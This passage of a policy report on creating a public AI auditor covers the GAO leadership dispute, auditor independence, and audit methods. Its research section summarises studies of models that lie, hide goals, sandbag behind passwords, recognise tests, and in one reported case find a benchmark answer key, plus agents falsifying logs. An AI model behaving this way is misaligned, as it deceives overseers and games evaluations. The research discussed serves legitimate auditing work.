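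Congress could also use procedural rules to slow down an executive-branch board. The Congressional Research Service suggests quorum and supermajority requirements, which would prevent a board from acting without a member of the minority party. But these requirements could also keep the board from opening an urgent audit, and the president could still dismiss its members, so putting the auditor in the legislative branch is simpler.

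### The fight over who leads GAO

The president can still have a role in choosing the head of an auditor in the legislative branch. GAO's head has a 15-year term and strong protection from removal, but the president nominates and the Senate confirms each new head. In November 2026, this appointment process became a serious test of GAO's independence.

Gene Dodaro's term as Comptroller General ended on December 29, 2025, and Orice Williams Brown, until then GAO's chief operating officer, became acting head. Under a 1980 law, a commission of ten members of Congress recommends at least three candidates to the president. According to Roll Call's *Interest groups say president should not pick next GAO chief* (2026), the commission consists of the leaders of both parties in both houses, the Senate's president pro tempore, and the chairs and senior minority members of two oversight committees. It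 had not formed by September 21, nearly nine months after Dodaro left.

GAO and the White House were already in conflict. GAO had repeatedly found that the administration broke the law by withholding money Congress had approved, most recently when it cancelled $810 million of spending. Russell Vought, who runs the White House budget office, had once said GAO should not exist. Dodaro replied that GAO's work had saved taxpayers over $1.2 trillion during his term, according to the Washington Examiner's *Senate and Trump on a collision course*. Vought later called GAO "hyper partisan".

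On November 16, President Trump nominated Eric Ueland, one of Vought's deputies. The commission never met. *Congress Must Reject Eric Ueland's Nomination as GAO Head* (2026), a letter from the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, states that commission members had less than 24 hours on November 11, a public holiday, to suggest names, and that GAO reportedly received Ueland's ethics paperwork before they could reply.

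One argument for Ueland as head of GAO is that few candidates know Congress, GAO's only client, as well as he does. *White House budget aide Ueland slated to head GAO* (Krawzak, 2026) describes him as an expert on legislative procedure who spent four years as Republican staff director of the Senate Budget Committee and had earlier been chief of staff to a Senate majority leader. At his hearing on November 19, he also promised that he would not be a "stooge" or a "lackey", and told senators "I'm not here as a plant" (Heckman and Newhouse, 2026, *‘I’m not here as a plant.’*).

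Some Republicans also wanted new leadership at GAO for reasons unrelated to Ueland. In January, the Foundation for American Innovation's *Congress Should Prioritize the Comptroller General Nomination and Reform GAO* (2026) urged senators to fill the post before the midterm elections. It said that GAO's estimated savings had fallen to $68 per dollar of its budget, from a ten-year average of $116, and that GAO had been slow to carry out reforms Congress had ordered. These complaints about performance are reasonable, but savings also depend on whether agencies and Congress follow GAO's advice, so a lower figure does not prove that the audits got worse.

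The case against Ueland is stronger. He would have to judge decisions made by an office he helped run. Before the hearing, senators sent him GAO rulings against that office, and he told them he had not read them. *Senate panel advances Eric Ueland’s nomination to lead GAO in party-line vote* (Bracken, 2026) reports that 540 former GAO employees warned in a letter that "even the strongest evidence becomes easy to dismiss" if one party considers GAO's leader partisan. That harm does not depend on how Ueland behaves. An AI developer that received a bad report from such an office could call the report political, and half of Congress might agree.

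The Senate's Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee approved Ueland's nomination on December 1 by eight votes to seven, along party lines. *Trump's GAO pick advanced by committee* (Heckman, 2026) reported that Thom Tillis, a retiring Republican, kept Ueland out of a group vote on many nominees, so the Senate would have to vote on him separately. John Curtis, a Republican who had found the nomination too partisan, accepted Ueland's promise of independence, according to Talking Points Memo's *Curtis Is Convinced Vought's Top Deputy Will Uphold GAO's 'Independence'* (2026).

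A long, secure term protects a bad appointment to run the GAO as well as a good one. *Trump's pick to run GAO faces confirmation hurdles in lame-duck Congress* (Heckman, 2026) reports that Democrats take control of Congress in January and that their Senate leader, Chuck Schumer, has committed them to a bipartisan process. If the Senate does not confirm Trump's nominee, Ueland, before the session ends, the nomination will lapse. If it does confirm him, his term will run until about late 2041, and Democrats will find it very hard to remove him because a president who wants to keep him can veto the joint resolution.

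### Letting Congress choose the auditor

More than a dozen groups, from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the left-leaning Public Citizen, asked Congress in September to take the president out of the process of appointing the Comptroller General. Roll Call reports that a 2025 bill by Representative Ed Case, a Democrat, would let Congress alone appoint and remove the Comptroller General. Congress set a precedent in 2023 when it took over appointing the Architect of the Capitol, who maintains its buildings.

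GAO has a statutory right to sue the executive branch for withholding money, though it has not used it in the current disputes. In *Buckley*, the Supreme Court held that Congress may not appoint officials who enforce the law, so such a lawsuit would be easier to challenge if Congress appointed GAO's head. An AI auditor would lose less from this change, because the design already leaves enforcement to others.

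Congress can be partisan too. If a simple majority chose the AI auditor, the party in power could install an ally for ten years just before an election. A law could instead require support from most of each party's members on the commission. The parties might then fail to agree, so the law should let a career official from the office serve as acting head, with full powers, until they agree. GAO has managed for more than two years at a time under acting heads, so a long vacancy is less worrying than a quick partisan appointment.

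### What the pollution auditors of Gujarat did

None of these rules would stop an auditor from going easy on a company. The best evidence on that danger comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment on 473 plants with the regulator, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They randomly assigned about half the plants to a reformed system and left the others to choose and pay their auditors as before.

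The reform had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- Independent technicians returned to a random sample of plants soon after an audit and repeated some of the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the technicians' readings.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, the most common pollutant, when 59% actually did. Many false readings were just below the limit. In the reformed group, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Some auditors worked in both groups at the same time. They reported more truthfully where the plant was not their client, so the difference came from the incentives rather than the auditors' skill or character.

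Plants in the reformed group also cut their pollution, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the largest cuts at the worst polluters. Gujarat's regulator could close a plant, which probably explains why the worst polluters reacted most. An AI auditor without a regulator behind it should not expect the same response.

The researchers changed several things at once, so the Gujarat experiment cannot show how much assignment, central payment or the repeat measurements each contributed. A legislature that copied only one of them could not know whether it would work alone. The experiment is a strong argument for changing the FRONTIER Act, under which a developer would choose its own auditor. But Gujarat had many auditors to draw from, and a technician could check a reading with a second instrument. By contrast, honest evaluators can disagree about whether a model's safeguards are adequate,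 so a bonus for matching someone else's judgment might reward conformity.

From the start, a public AI auditor would pay its staff salaries and have its managers choose the audit teams, but it would not automatically have repeat checks. The office could send a second team to repeat part of perhaps one audit in five, without showing it the first team's conclusions. If second teams regularly found more problems at one developer than the first teams had, the managers would know where to look for favouritism.

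### Hiring from AI companies and leaving for them

Salaried auditors can still hope for a job with the developers they audit. Governments have also recruited senior staff from the developers. Paul Christiano, who had led alignment research at OpenAI, became head of AI safety at CAISI's predecessor in 2024, and the UK AI Security Institute hired Geoffrey Irving from Google DeepMind. A government auditor of AI developers would probably have to recruit from them too.

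The usual remedy is recusal, which keeps former employees away from audits of their old company, but it is only a partial solution when there are about five developers. A former Google engineer who audits OpenAI has no former colleagues to protect, but may still own Google shares, which could rise if OpenAI received a damaging report. OpenAI would also worry about what the engineer might tell Google later. Auditors should therefore sell their shares in every developer, including their former employer, before they start.

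Selling shares in a developer can be expensive or, if the company is private, impossible for a time. Executive branch officials can postpone the capital gains tax when ethics rules force them to sell, but legislative branch staff cannot. The main federal criminal law against official decisions that affect one's own investments also does not cover legislative branch staff. If Congress put an AI auditor in the legislative branch, it would have to write both rules into the new law. A recruit who could not sell would have to wait or work on subjects unrelated to the developers.

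Evidence is mixed on whether the prospect of an industry job makes government staff more lenient. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) found that US patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (DeHaan, Kedia and colleagues, 2015) found that lawyers at the SEC, the US stock market regulator, had generally been tougher in court if they later joined firms defending its targets, perhaps to show their skill. An AI auditor's staff could build a reputation for thoroughness through published reports, but a decision not to follow up a suspicious log would be as hard for outsiders to notice as an examiner's leniency.

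Departing staff can also take the audit plan with them. The Securities and Exchange Commission found that the accounting firm KPMG hired people from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) and obtained confidential lists of the audits that the board was about to inspect. One source of the lists was a PCAOB employee who hoped for a job at KPMG. KPMG staff then reviewed and revised the files for some of those audits before the inspectors arrived. In 2019 KPMG paid a $50 million penalty for this and for cheating on internal training exams. A developer that knew which test records an auditor wanted could review and revise them in the same way.

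US law makes senior bank examiners wait one year before working for a bank they recently examined. An AI auditor could extend that rule to every developer, because it would audit the same few companies every year. It could also pay people during the wait so that the rule did not deter recruits. If 30 of 300 staff left for industry each year and each received $300,000, the payments would total $9 million, a tenth of the office's estimated budget. The waiting period starts only after someone leaves, so staff should also have to report any job talks with a developer immediately and lose access to that developer's files and audit plans the same day.

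## Whether auditors can check training runs and safety claims

Even a fully independent auditor can't tell whether a developer's safety claim is true without criteria to measure it against, evidence to weigh, and enough skill to understand both. Auditors could mostly use SAIs' existing methods to check claims about a company's records, such as how much computing power it used or which tests it ran. They can sometimes disprove a developer's claims about how a model behaves, but no known method can prove that a model is safe.

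### Criteria, evidence and competence

Auditors can use a developer's published safety policy as the criteria for a compliance audit, but they have no agreed benchmark for checking a claim that the developer's safeguards are "adequate". *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) lists the lack of standard audit tools and metrics among the main obstacles to auditing AI.

AI developers reportedly often regard documentation as time-consuming and optional because their industry moves so fast. A legal duty to keep records would fix much of this, but it would not provide evidence of how a model will answer questions nobody has asked it yet.

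The skills an auditor needs depend on the claim being checked. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) compares three levels of audit. Audits of a model's behaviour need scarce AI safety specialists, and their results go out of date quickly as people invent new ways around the safeguards. Audits of the systems around a model, such as access controls and monitoring, rely more on ordinary IT and security skills. Audits of governance need the least technical expertise, and their results last longest. The paper is about companies' internal auditors, but a public office would need the same skills.

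| Developer's claim | Evidence | What an auditor could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| "We trained this model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations." | Training logs, chip records, suppliers' invoices | Reasonable assurance |
| "We ran every test in our policy before release." | The policy, test logs, release records | Reasonable assurance |
| "Only 40 employees can copy the weights." | Access lists, login records, break-in tests | Reasonable assurance about the list, less about whether a thief could get around it |
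| "Our filter blocks 99% of requests for help with weapons." | The auditor's own attempts to get past the filter | A rate for the attacks tried so far |
| "The model cannot help someone build a biological weapon." | Tests by experts, including on a specially trained copy | Disproof if the model helps, otherwise limited assurance at most |

SAI methods suit the first three claims well. The last two need methods that researchers are still developing.

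### What SAIs have learned from auditing algorithms

SAIs have some experience checking claims about government software. In 2022 the Dutch SAI examined nine algorithms at nine public organisations, chosen for their effect on people, their risks and their variety. The government had no set of basic requirements for algorithms, so the auditors used one they had written in 2021 in consultation with many public bodies. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022) reports that only three of the nine algorithms met all the requirements.

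The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022) found that three of the nine algorithms met basic requirements: one decided whether people were medically fit to drive, one matched traffic fines to vehicle registrations, and one checked benefit payments. The police had not checked for bias in a system that predicted where crimes would happen. The office responsible for identity data had outsourced an algorithm that judged passport photographs, and could not itself verify the judgments. Six of the nine organisations did not know which employees had access to the algorithm and its data.

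Most of these failings concerned missing checks, unclear responsibilities and loose access controls. A frontier developer could have the same problems, and an auditor can find all of them without understanding the mathematics of the algorithm. The Dutch auditors also published their requirements before they audited anyone, so the organisations had less reason to call the requirements arbitrary. An auditor of frontier developers could do the same.

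On November 24, 2020, the SAIs of Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the United Kingdom also published a joint guide to auditing machine learning (software that learns its rules from data), according to AI Standards Hub's *Auditing machine learning algorithms* (2020). Bundesrechnungshof's *White Paper on Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* explains that they based it partly on their own pilot audits. Brazil's audit office has since worked with the five on a catalogue of questions and a tool for collecting evidence, described in National Audit Office's *AI auditing tool*. The catalogue covers an AI system's governance, data, testing before use, later changes and live operation.

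Beckstrom writes in *Auditing Machine Learning Algorithms* that auditing algorithms does "not necessarily" require highly specialised knowledge, because much of the work resembles any other project audit. Auditors without that knowledge need good documentation and staff at the audited body who understand the model. The National Audit Office's *How to audit artificial intelligence models* sets a higher bar by expecting auditors to know the principles of machine learning, common programming languages and the basics of cloud computing.

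For large language models, the kind that frontier developers build, Brand, Hoffmann and Van der Merwe (2025), in *Development of effective methods and tools for the auditing of AI algorithms*, recommend a different approach in which SAIs examine three layers: how the developer governs itself, what the model can do before release, and how each application uses it. They tried a more general version of their method on a system that supports Dutch decisions on short-stay visas, using only the government's public register of algorithms. They found no information about training data, data security, or tests for bias or robustness. They say this was a desk exercise and not a full audit, but it illustrates how little an auditor can learn from documents written for the public.

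They also expect that auditors will mostly verify that developers used the right technical tools, without applying the tools themselves. That may be enough for a visa system, but not for a claim about biological weapons, where the auditor needs to know whether the developer's tests would have detected the danger.

### A worked audit of training runs

Suppose a law requires developers to register every training run of more than 10²⁴ operations and to evaluate each resulting model before employees use it. This threshold is a hundredth of the one in the House bills, so a developer's register includes many experiments as well as its flagship model. One developer reports that it did both for all 600 of its runs last year.

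The auditors first need definitions of three terms. A "training run" should include all repeated training of the same model, or the company could split a large run into several below the threshold. "Evaluated" should mean that the company completed every test its safety policy requires. "Internal use" should begin when any employee outside the team that trains and tests the model can give it tasks.

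The auditors then check whether the register is complete, starting with the developer's chips. An Nvidia H100 performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training, so a run at the threshold takes about 700,000 chip-hours. A developer with 100,000 of these chips has 876 million chip-hours a year to account for.

| Use of the chips | Million chip-hours | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Registered training runs | 500 | Run register and training logs |
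| Answering customers' requests | 200 | Customers' bills and server logs |
| Smaller experiments | 90 | Records of the software that assigns jobs to chips |
| Idle or under repair | 50 | Maintenance and power records |
| Unexplained | 36 | None |
| **Total** | **876** | Chip purchases and rental contracts |

The unexplained hours would be enough for about 50 unregistered runs at the threshold. They may have an innocent explanation, such as runs that crashed and were restarted, but the company would have to show the auditors records of the crashes.

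Power bills are a useful check because the electricity company has no reason to help hide a training run. If each busy chip, with its share of the servers and cooling, draws 1.4 kilowatts, running all the developer's chips for a year takes about 1.2 billion kilowatt-hours. A developer that claimed half its chips were idle could not easily explain a bill that high. But auditors would also need the job records, because the bill does not show how much power went to training and how much to answering customers. The unexplained 36 million chip-hours would also account for only about 4% of the bill, too little to stand out.

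Auditors would also ask chip suppliers and cloud companies what they had sold or rented to the developer, and compare the answers with the developer's payments. Otherwise the developer could leave a whole data centre out of the total. They should get logs from a supplier where they can, since the agents in the Hugging Face attack falsified parts of the record of their actions.

Next, the auditors test whether the entries are true. For each run they select, they compare the date of the last required test with the date when employees first had access to the model. They also check whether employees used the same version that the company tested, by comparing the digital fingerprints of the two. A fingerprint is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file.

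Suppose 1% of the entries are false. A randomly chosen entry then has a 0.99 chance of being true, and *n* checks have a 0.99ⁿ chance of finding only true entries. For a 95% chance of finding at least one false entry, the auditors need 0.99ⁿ to be no higher than 0.05:

*n* = ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

They therefore need 299 checks. This figure assumes a large register. If the register had 600 entries, six of them false, 235 checks would be enough, because the auditors never draw the same entry twice. The figure of 299 also assumes that the auditors recognise every false entry they see. If they recognised only half, they would need 598 checks in a large register.

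A register can contain false entries even if a sample of it has none. If only one of the 600 entries were false, 299 checks would have a 50% chance of including it, and that entry might be for the company's most powerful model. The auditors should therefore check all the largest runs and randomly sample the rest. At the House bills' threshold of 10²⁶ operations, they would not need to sample, because 100,000 chips could complete at most 12 such runs a year.

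The formula can't help auditors find runs that are missing from the register, because they draw their sample from it. A missing run has no chance of selection, even if they check all 600 entries. The Dutch SAI found a register with this problem in 2024. Dutch News' *Government use of AI unregulated and open to risk* (2024) reports that the auditors counted 433 AI systems that the government was using or had tested, and that the official register listed only 5% of them. Someone sampling from that register could have selected only about 22 systems and none of the other 411.

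To find runs missing from the register, the auditors have to sample something other than the register. They could pick a chip and an hour at random, find out what the chip was doing, and look for the matching entry. If unregistered runs took up 1% of all chip time, 299 checks would have a 95% chance of finding one. A single run at the threshold would take up 0.08%, so the auditors would need about 3,800 checks for the same chance of finding it. Software could do most of these checks, because the job records are digital.

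If everything matched, the auditors could give reasonable assurance that the company had evaluated its models before using them, but they still would not know whether the evaluations were any good. In the bridge audit, engineers checked the quality of the inspections by reinspecting some of the bridges. An AI auditor would similarly have to retest some of the models, and researchers have begun to measure how much access that requires.

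### How much access an auditor needs

In simulated audits published on November 25, 2026, Goyal and colleagues varied the auditor's access, data and computing. Access ranged from a model's final answer alone to the layers of calculation inside it. Data was the number of questions the auditor could ask the model or the number of its replies the auditor could study. Computing was measured by the size of the probe, a small neural network they trained to carry out the audit. They ran each combination 64 times.

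| Audit task | Models audited | Queries or transcripts | Probe size (parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups of people | 1,650 small classifiers | 4 to 100 per estimate | 500 to 200,000 |
| Detect when a developer passes off the model's response to a different question | 1,500 small classifiers | 1 to 1,400 per model | 500 to 100,000 |
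| Detect when a language model is lying | Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B and Qwen 72B | 100 to 3,000 per model | About 1,200 to 30,000 |

In the fairness task, data and computing mattered most. With larger probes, more queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, while more access reduced it by 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is a property of the model's answers, so an auditor can measure it by collecting more answers.

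For the other two tasks, the researchers scored each probe by how well it separated bad responses from honest ones, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. When the probe was given only the final prediction, it scored about 0.5 at detecting manipulated responses, however many queries it had. Access to the model's raw score improved the probe's result by 0.08 on average, and access to the internal layers nearest the output and the input improved it by 0.06 and 0.05 respectively. A developer can easily swap one answer for another, but faking all the calculations behind it would be harder.

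In the lie detection task, nearly all the benefit came from the layer closest to the output, which added 0.13 to the probe's score on average. Each deeper layer added 0.01 or less. With the closest layer and 100 transcripts, the probe scored 0.92, slightly better than the 0.90 it scored with 3,000 transcripts but without that layer. With the layer and 3,000 transcripts, it scored 0.98. Making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035 with 3,000 transcripts.

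The lie detectors were trained on models that researchers had told to deceive, and they did much worse on other kinds of lies. On lies such as a model's denial that it knew the answer to a dangerous question, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67, even with full access and the most data. On one kind of lie, the probes for Llama and Mistral did no better than guessing. More access sometimes made the results worse, perhaps because the probe learned details specific to the lies it was trained on. An auditor will rarely know in advance what kind of lie to look for, so 0.67 is probably the more realistic figure.

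These experiments were small. The classifiers had only five inputs each, and the language models were well short of frontier size. The researchers also needed to know the right answers to train the probes, and the charts show the best of the 64 runs, while a real auditor would have only one attempt. But better methods could achieve more with the same resources. The exact numbers are therefore a poor guide to a law on frontier AI, but the pattern is useful. A legislature should give auditors the right to look inside a model if they have to check its honesty, and might be able to limit that right to a few layers if a developer worried about theft.

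### Searching for hidden goals and abilities

*Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which teams searched a model for a goal that its makers had deliberately hidden. According to Goyal and colleagues, a team with access to the model's weights and training data found the goal, while the team that could only send the model questions did not. The result favours deep access, but the successful team had both the weights and the training data, so it is hard to tell which mattered more.

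A larger experiment suggests that access to the weights is not enough. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) hid 14 kinds of behaviour in 56 models, including flattery and secret loyalty to a country, and trained the models not to confess. An AI investigator examined each model with different tools and could make ten guesses at the hidden behaviour. At least one guess was right in 35.5% of attempts when the investigator could only chat with the model, and in 58% when a second AI model wrote many varied openings for the target model to continue.

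The best tools did not look inside the model. Tools that read or changed its internal calculations helped somewhat with the easier models and hardly at all with many of the harder ones. The investigator, a small model called Claude Haiku 4.5, often made poor use of the evidence it found, so a skilled human team might have done better. None of the tools gave the investigator the training data, which the successful team had in 2025. Auditors should therefore ask for the training data as well as the weights.

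A dangerous model might also perform badly on a test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest organised at the UK AI Security Institute. One team prepared five models and trained two of them to underperform unless a password appeared in the question. The other three did not sandbag but had odd habits meant to mislead the auditors, such as switching languages.

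Three or four auditors then had a combined 160 hours to find the sandbagging models. They classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one that was sandbagging and wrongly flagging all three that were not. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models further, they classified two correctly, fewer than the 2.5 expected from random guessing.

The auditors found a way to measure what the models could do. After training on a single correct example of the task, both sandbagging models performed at their full ability. Some models that had not been sandbagging also improved, so the method could not reliably show which ones had been. But an auditor can judge whether a model is dangerous without knowing whether it was sandbagging. A law on access should therefore let auditors train a copy of the model, on the company's premises, before they test it. Taylor and colleagues warn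 that models trained to respond to a password may be easier to unlock than models that learned to sandbag by themselves.

### When a model recognises a test

An AI model can behave differently when it is being tested, whereas a financial auditor can assume that an account book does not change when somebody opens it. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) collects published cases in which models recognised that they were being tested. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had worked out which benchmark its questions came from, found the answer key and used it.

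Models often recognise a test without mentioning it. Anthropic's researchers found internal signs that the model thought it was being tested in about 26% of the problems in a well-known coding benchmark and 16% of a test of destructive behaviour, but in under 1% of real conversations with users who had agreed to share them. An auditor who relied only on what models wrote would miss many of these cases.

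A model that recognises a test is a problem for the auditor if it then behaves differently. OpenAI and the research group Apollo found that models took more covert actions when researchers suppressed the models' reasoning about being tested, and fewer when researchers added such reasoning. Vishwarupe and colleagues define the "evaluation differential" as the rate of a behaviour in tests minus its rate in ordinary use. In their worked example, a model schemes in 5% of tests, which looks safe under a 10% limit, but a differential of minus 20 percentage points means that it schemes in 25% of cases in ordinary use.

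They also prove that an average score cannot reveal the differential. A model that behaves well in every test and badly in every real case has the same average as one that behaves well half the time in both. To tell the two models apart, an auditor has to measure behaviour in tests and in ordinary use separately.

Other evidence suggests that the effect is often small. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 seemed largely able to tell tests from real use internally, but that this had only modestly affected its behaviour so far. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites research in which adding or removing written thoughts about being tested made little or no difference to open-weight models' answers. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, argues that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless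 they specify which kind of awareness the researchers measured.

Auditors cannot assume that the effect is small for the model they are examining. In 2025 Anthropic chose not to publish full results from tests of Claude Haiku 4.5 in extreme situations, such as a chance to blackmail someone. According to a passage quoted by Willison (2025), the company did not trust the results because the model had clearly shown that it recognised the tests.

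When a model may have recognised a test, how much the result shows depends on the claim. If the model gives useful help with a weapon during the test, it has that ability, whether or not it recognised the test. Test results give much weaker support to a claim that the model rarely deceives people, because a model that recognised the test might have behaved better than usual. Auditors can therefore disprove a safety claim with one clear counterexample, but they cannot confirm it even with many good results. This helps explain why the highest AI Assurance Levels are not yet achievable.

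Statutory access would let a public auditor, unlike an outside researcher, compare test results with how models behave in real use. The auditor could examine a random sample of real conversations, after the company had removed users' identities, and logs of the work that models do inside the company. If a model deceived testers in 1% of cases but employees in 4%, the auditor would know that the tests had underestimated the problem. This would not work for a model nobody had used yet, so the auditor would have to return after its release.

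### Staff, pay and computing

A public auditor would need money for specialists and computing as well as for ordinary audit staff. Stein and colleagues' estimate of hundreds of staff implies a cost of about $90 million a year if the office employs 300 people. Renting 1,000 advanced chips all year at $2.50 an hour each would add about $22 million, for a total of about $112 million.

| Body | Resources |
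|---|---|
| Proposed auditor | About $112 million a year, with 300 staff |
| GAO | About $812 million a year |
| CAISI | $10 million in 2024 for its predecessor, and about $100 million a year implied by a draft House bill |
| UK AI Security Institute | £100 million to start the taskforce that became the institute, in 2023 |
| EU AI Office unit for general-purpose models | 36 staff shortly before enforcement began in 2026 |

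The auditor would cost about 14% of GAO's budget, which is close to what the draft bill would give CAISI. This would be a large new programme for GAO, but not an unrealistic one. Most other SAIs could not afford it alone.

The auditor could use the rented chips to analyse logs and test smaller models. Tests of a frontier model would normally have to run on the developer's own computers. The law should require the developer to provide this computing capacity and the auditor to pay for it at cost.

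Pay would be harder to arrange. The general US federal pay scale tops out just below $200,000, and frontier developers have advertised research jobs paying well over $300,000, not counting shares. But the office would need to hire only a minority of its staff from that market. With $90 million, it could employ 240 auditors, lawyers and security experts at $250,000 each and 60 AI specialists at $500,000 each, including overheads. Congress would have to exempt the specialists from the usual pay limits.

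More money would not solve every problem. The two rounds of the sandbagging contest took 240 hours of work, which would cost about $40,000 at $300,000 a year per person, not counting preparation and computing. The auditors failed because they lacked a reliable method. EUROSAI likewise concluded from its 2026 audit that SAIs need better skills, methods and tools for AI. The office should therefore spend part of its budget on research and on similar contests, in which its own staff look for problems that someone else has planted in a model. An auditor who found only two of five planted problems in such an exercise would know to give no more than limited assurance about a real model.

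## Whether audit reports without penalties change behaviour

If the proposed office found that a developer's safety claim was false, someone else would have to act on the finding. The office could not fine the developer or stop a release, because the Supreme Court does not let an auditor in the legislative branch exercise executive power. Most SAIs also have no power to punish, yet governments follow much of their advice. However, the best evidence suggests that audits deter wrongdoing mainly when police and courts can act on the findings.

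### How a report leads to action

As in the bridge audit, an SAI's report influences the audited body through publication, hearings, recommendations and follow-up. The auditors can also refer suspected offences to a prosecutor or regulator. In 2021, for example, GAO reported that the Small Business Administration had too few controls against fraud in its COVID-19 disaster loans, and recommended a plan to oversee the loans. The agency then screened applications automatically and checked them against tax records. According to GAO's *Performance and Accountability Report* for fiscal year 2025, this kept $16.6 billion from going to ineligible or fraudulent applicants.

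Hearings have become a weaker source of pressure. GAO's senior staff testified to Congress 46 times in fiscal year 2025, against a target of 90, partly because committees held fewer hearings. But members and witnesses cited GAO's work at more than 185 other hearings. Congress can also turn GAO's advice into law. GAO (2026) counts more than 60 instructions to agencies in the latest annual defence act that were consistent with its work, though Congress might have given some of them without it.

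### How often agencies follow GAO's advice

GAO reported that by the end of fiscal year 2025, agencies had implemented 77% of the recommendations it made in fiscal year 2020, just short of its 80% target. The rate for fiscal year 2024 was 70%, but GAO had then given agencies four years to act instead of five. The extra year probably explains at least part of the increase.

Before GAO counts a recommendation as implemented, its staff must verify and document that the agency has acted, and a senior executive reviews each case. GAO does not count partial implementation, which makes its implementation rate conservative. However, the rate includes changes that agencies would have made without GAO, and it gives easy and hard recommendations equal weight.

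Agencies may also implement the most important recommendations last. GAO writes to department heads about "priority" recommendations, such as those that could save large sums or fix serious mismanagement. NASA Watch's *Government Accountability Office* (2026) quotes one such letter to NASA. NASA had implemented 72% of GAO's recommendations from five years earlier, but no priority recommendations since GAO's previous letter in August 2025. Four priority recommendations remained open, too few to support a general conclusion.

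Federal agencies have a strong reason to heed GAO's reports, because Congress controls their budgets. GAO's *Fiscal Year 2027 Performance Plan* states that 96% of its audit resources go to work that Congress requests or requires. An agency that ignores a GAO report therefore risks displeasing Congress. A privately funded AI developer would not face this risk.

### Brazil's audit lottery

Implementation rates cannot show what agencies would have done without an audit. Brazil offers better evidence because it chose which municipalities to audit by lottery. In 2003 its federal Comptroller-General's office, the CGU, began auditing how municipalities spent federal money. The CGU belongs to the executive branch and is not Brazil's SAI, which is the Federal Court of Accounts, but its audits were similar to an SAI's. The CGU sent 10 to 15 auditors to each selected municipality for one or two weeks,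 published their findings online, and sent the reports to the Federal Court of Accounts.

When Brazilian voters learned of audit findings before an election, they punished corrupt mayors. *Exposing Corrupt Politicians* (Ferraz and Finan, 2007) compared municipalities that the CGU audited before the 2004 elections with those it audited afterwards. The study covered 373 municipalities, according to J-PAL's *Politicians, Publicly-Released Audits of Corruption, and Electoral Outcomes in Brazil*. The audits reduced sitting mayors' chances of re-election by about 20%, and by more in places with a local radio station.

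By 2015 the CGU had carried out 2,241 audits in 1,949 municipalities, so it had audited some of them more than once. *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2018) compared municipalities that had been audited before with those facing their first audit. Corruption was 8% lower in the previously audited municipalities.

The average municipality received 15 million reais a year from the federal government, and officials diverted about 30% of the money the auditors examined. If officials diverted the same share of all federal transfers, the loss would be 4.5 million reais a year, and cutting it by 8% would save 360,000. Avis and colleagues put the total saving at about 567,000 reais a year for each municipality, because audits also affected neighbouring municipalities. Municipalities with local media cut their corruption by 7.5% after the CGU audited one more of their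 neighbours.

The researchers then used a statistical model to separate the possible causes of the fall in corruption. Voters might have removed the worst mayors, better candidates might have stood for election, or mayors might have behaved better because they feared losing votes or facing police and prosecutors. In the model, fear of legal and other consequences outside elections explained 72% of the fall. An earlier audit also made later legal action, such as a police crackdown or a conviction, 20% more likely. The 72% depends on the model's assumptions, whereas the 8% estimate comes directly from comparing municipalities that the lottery had selected.

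The threat of an audit can change behaviour before the audit takes place. In 2009 the CGU told 120 municipalities that it would audit 30 of them a year later. According to Avis and colleagues, this warning reduced the share of purchases involving waste or corruption by about 20%. In an experiment with village building projects in Indonesia, about 24% of reported spending was missing, and the certainty of an audit reduced this by eight percentage points.

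Other results are less encouraging. Avis and colleagues found no evidence that Brazil's audits reduced mismanagement, as opposed to corruption. Ferrali and Kim's *How to reduce bureaucratic corruption?* studied bureaucrats in the same municipalities. The only short-term improvement it found was in management practices. This improvement lasted four years and occurred only in highly corrupt municipalities. In Puerto Rico, audit reports published just before an election reduced corruption, but the effect later faded.

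The lack of an effect on mismanagement matters for AI because many of a developer's failings would be missing checks or careless records rather than lies. GAO's rate suggests that audited bodies fix such problems when auditors tell them exactly what to change and keep checking. An AI auditor should therefore put at least as much effort into follow-up as into publicity.

### Mayors have voters, companies have customers

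Voters who read about a corrupt mayor have lost money themselves and can vote the mayor out. But an AI developer's customers may be happy with its product even if the company skipped a safety test, and the victims of a catastrophe might never have been its customers. Some investors might even welcome news that the company had shortened its tests to release a model sooner, unless they expected a lawsuit or a ban.

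Companies also face pressures that mayors don't. A business customer can switch to another developer much more easily than a voter can move to another town, and a government can refuse to buy a model with a bad audit report. Researchers who care about safety can leave for a competitor. A developer that sells shares to the public also risks lawsuits from investors if it misleads them about its audits. But when all the leading developers have similar failings, customers and staff have no better developer to move to.

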